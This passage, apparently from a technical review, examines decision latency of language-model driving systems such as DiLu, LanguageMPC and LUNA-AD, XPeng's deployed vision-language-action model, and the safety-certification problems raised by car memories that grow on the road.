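*EvoAD* proposes that vehicles already in use store reflections on past drives and retrieve them to improve later plans, without retraining the model. But its reported results come from NAVSIM, not from vehicles in use. None of the vehicle trials described here compares the same car with and without written lessons from its crashes.

### How far the car travels before the model answers

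Wen and colleagues report that DiLu takes 5 to 10 seconds to make one decision, including the time spent waiting for OpenAI's servers. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 125 to 250 m in that time. If the simulator hadn't paused for each answer, DiLu could have made only three to six decisions in a 30-second drive instead of 30.

A newer model isn't always faster. *ADRD* (2025) ran DiLu with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, and measured 14.3 seconds per decision in normal traffic and 12.7 seconds in the densest traffic. *LanguageMPC* (2023) reports a shorter average delay of about 2.5 seconds for a system in which the language model adjusts the priorities of a separate controller. In emergencies, a rule-based check let the model skip part of its work and answer in under 1.5 seconds.

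The shortest delays come from small models that write little or no text. LUNA-AD takes 192 milliseconds to choose a manoeuvre. NVIDIA's blog post *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (10 November 2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model with 2 billion parameters. The post's AI-generated summary gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to planned path on NVIDIA's vehicle computer. The figure is NVIDIA's own, and it is unclear from the summary whether it includes written reasoning, which the model produces only when needed.

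| System | What the delay covers | Delay | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | Reasoning and decision | 5–10 s | 125–250 m |
| DiLu with o3-mini | Reasoning and decision | 12.7–14.3 s | 317–358 m |
| LanguageMPC | Reasoning and guidance for a controller | About 2.5 s | 63 m |
| Model in the Lexus | New controller settings | 1.6–2.0 s | 41–50 m |
| ReCogDrive in the van | Planned path | About 0.8 s | 20 m |
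| LUNA-AD | Choice of manoeuvre | 0.192 s | 4.8 m |
| LUNA-AD | Written explanation | About 16.5 s | 413 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Camera image to planned path | 0.16–0.19 s | 4–4.8 m |

These delays don't all cover the same work. LUNA-AD's 192-millisecond delay excludes perception and the motion planner, and Yao and colleagues measured it on desktop graphics cards instead of a car's computer. In the Lexus, the controllers kept using the old settings until the new ones arrived.

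DiLu prefers a following distance of 30 m. If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of 25 m for each second it takes to start braking after the car in front does, so 30 m allows a delay of 1.2 seconds. If the car in front braked hard, DiLu and LanguageMPC would both be too slow, even with LanguageMPC's shortcut running close to its 1.5-second limit, unless separate software braked first.

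*LanguageMPC* justifies the slower decisions by arguing that high-level driving choices usually change gradually and a controller can handle the details. This is reasonable for deciding whether to overtake a truck a few hundred metres ahead, but less so for a sudden cut-in, when the right manoeuvre can change within a second.

Reflection after a failure can take minutes because it is meant to improve later drives, but reflection before acting delays the car's response. IRR-Drive, which reflects before acting, needs roughly three seconds in hard scenes. LUNA-AD takes 16.5 seconds to write an explanation, but its small model keeps making decisions in the meantime, so the car doesn't have to wait. The explanation comes too late to help with the situation that prompted it.

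### Production cars and robotaxis in late 2026

Vision-language-action models are already in cars that people can buy. *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, covers a November event held by the carmaker XPeng. XPeng's driver-assistance system uses the company's second-generation model to control the car. According to XPeng, assisted driving made up more than half of the distance driven in the first month after release.

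According to ifanr, XPeng has also begun using its technology to offer passengers rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and it aims to start a driverless demonstration service in some areas by the end of 2026. Another feature, due in December, adjusts how the car slows down while a person is driving. In all these uses, the system acts on the car directly instead of only advising the driver.

A car with a "vision-language-action" model doesn't necessarily reason in words while driving. The ifanr report doesn't describe any written reasoning, or a memory in which the car stores lessons from its own mistakes. Customers receive improvements as new software. From December, for example, XPeng plans to send a smaller model, distilled from the full one, to older cars with less powerful chips.

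According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Edge also does its learning before release. The company reports that reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator improved driving performance by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. A second model, AlpaJudge, grades the written reasoning, and developers can use the grades to select training examples or as a reward. They can therefore use written reasoning to improve the driving model, but through retraining rather than a memory that grows in the car. Neither NVIDIA's post nor the ifanr report gives data that isolate the effect of reflection.

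Engineers can test the exact version of new software that customers will receive, which is a clear advantage over a memory that grows on the road. A car that adds lessons to its memory as it drives may behave differently a month after its safety tests. Two cars with the same software could also eventually make different decisions in the same scene.

Feakins and colleagues find it difficult to make a safety case even for a language model that doesn't change. Carmakers may have to vouch for a general-purpose model that another company trained, with little access to its data or inner workings. The researchers drafted a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, using two international standards for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers engineering limits such as delay, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI, including whether a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The researchers found that existing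 methods left gaps in both parts of the argument. They also leave open what duties carmakers would have under the EU's AI Act for a model they can't inspect internally.

A growing memory would add to these difficulties, particularly in a system like RESPOND, where an untested correction can become an automatic response. To approve such a system, engineers would have to check each new entry before the car could use it, or show that separate safety rules would block any dangerous action the memory might lead to.
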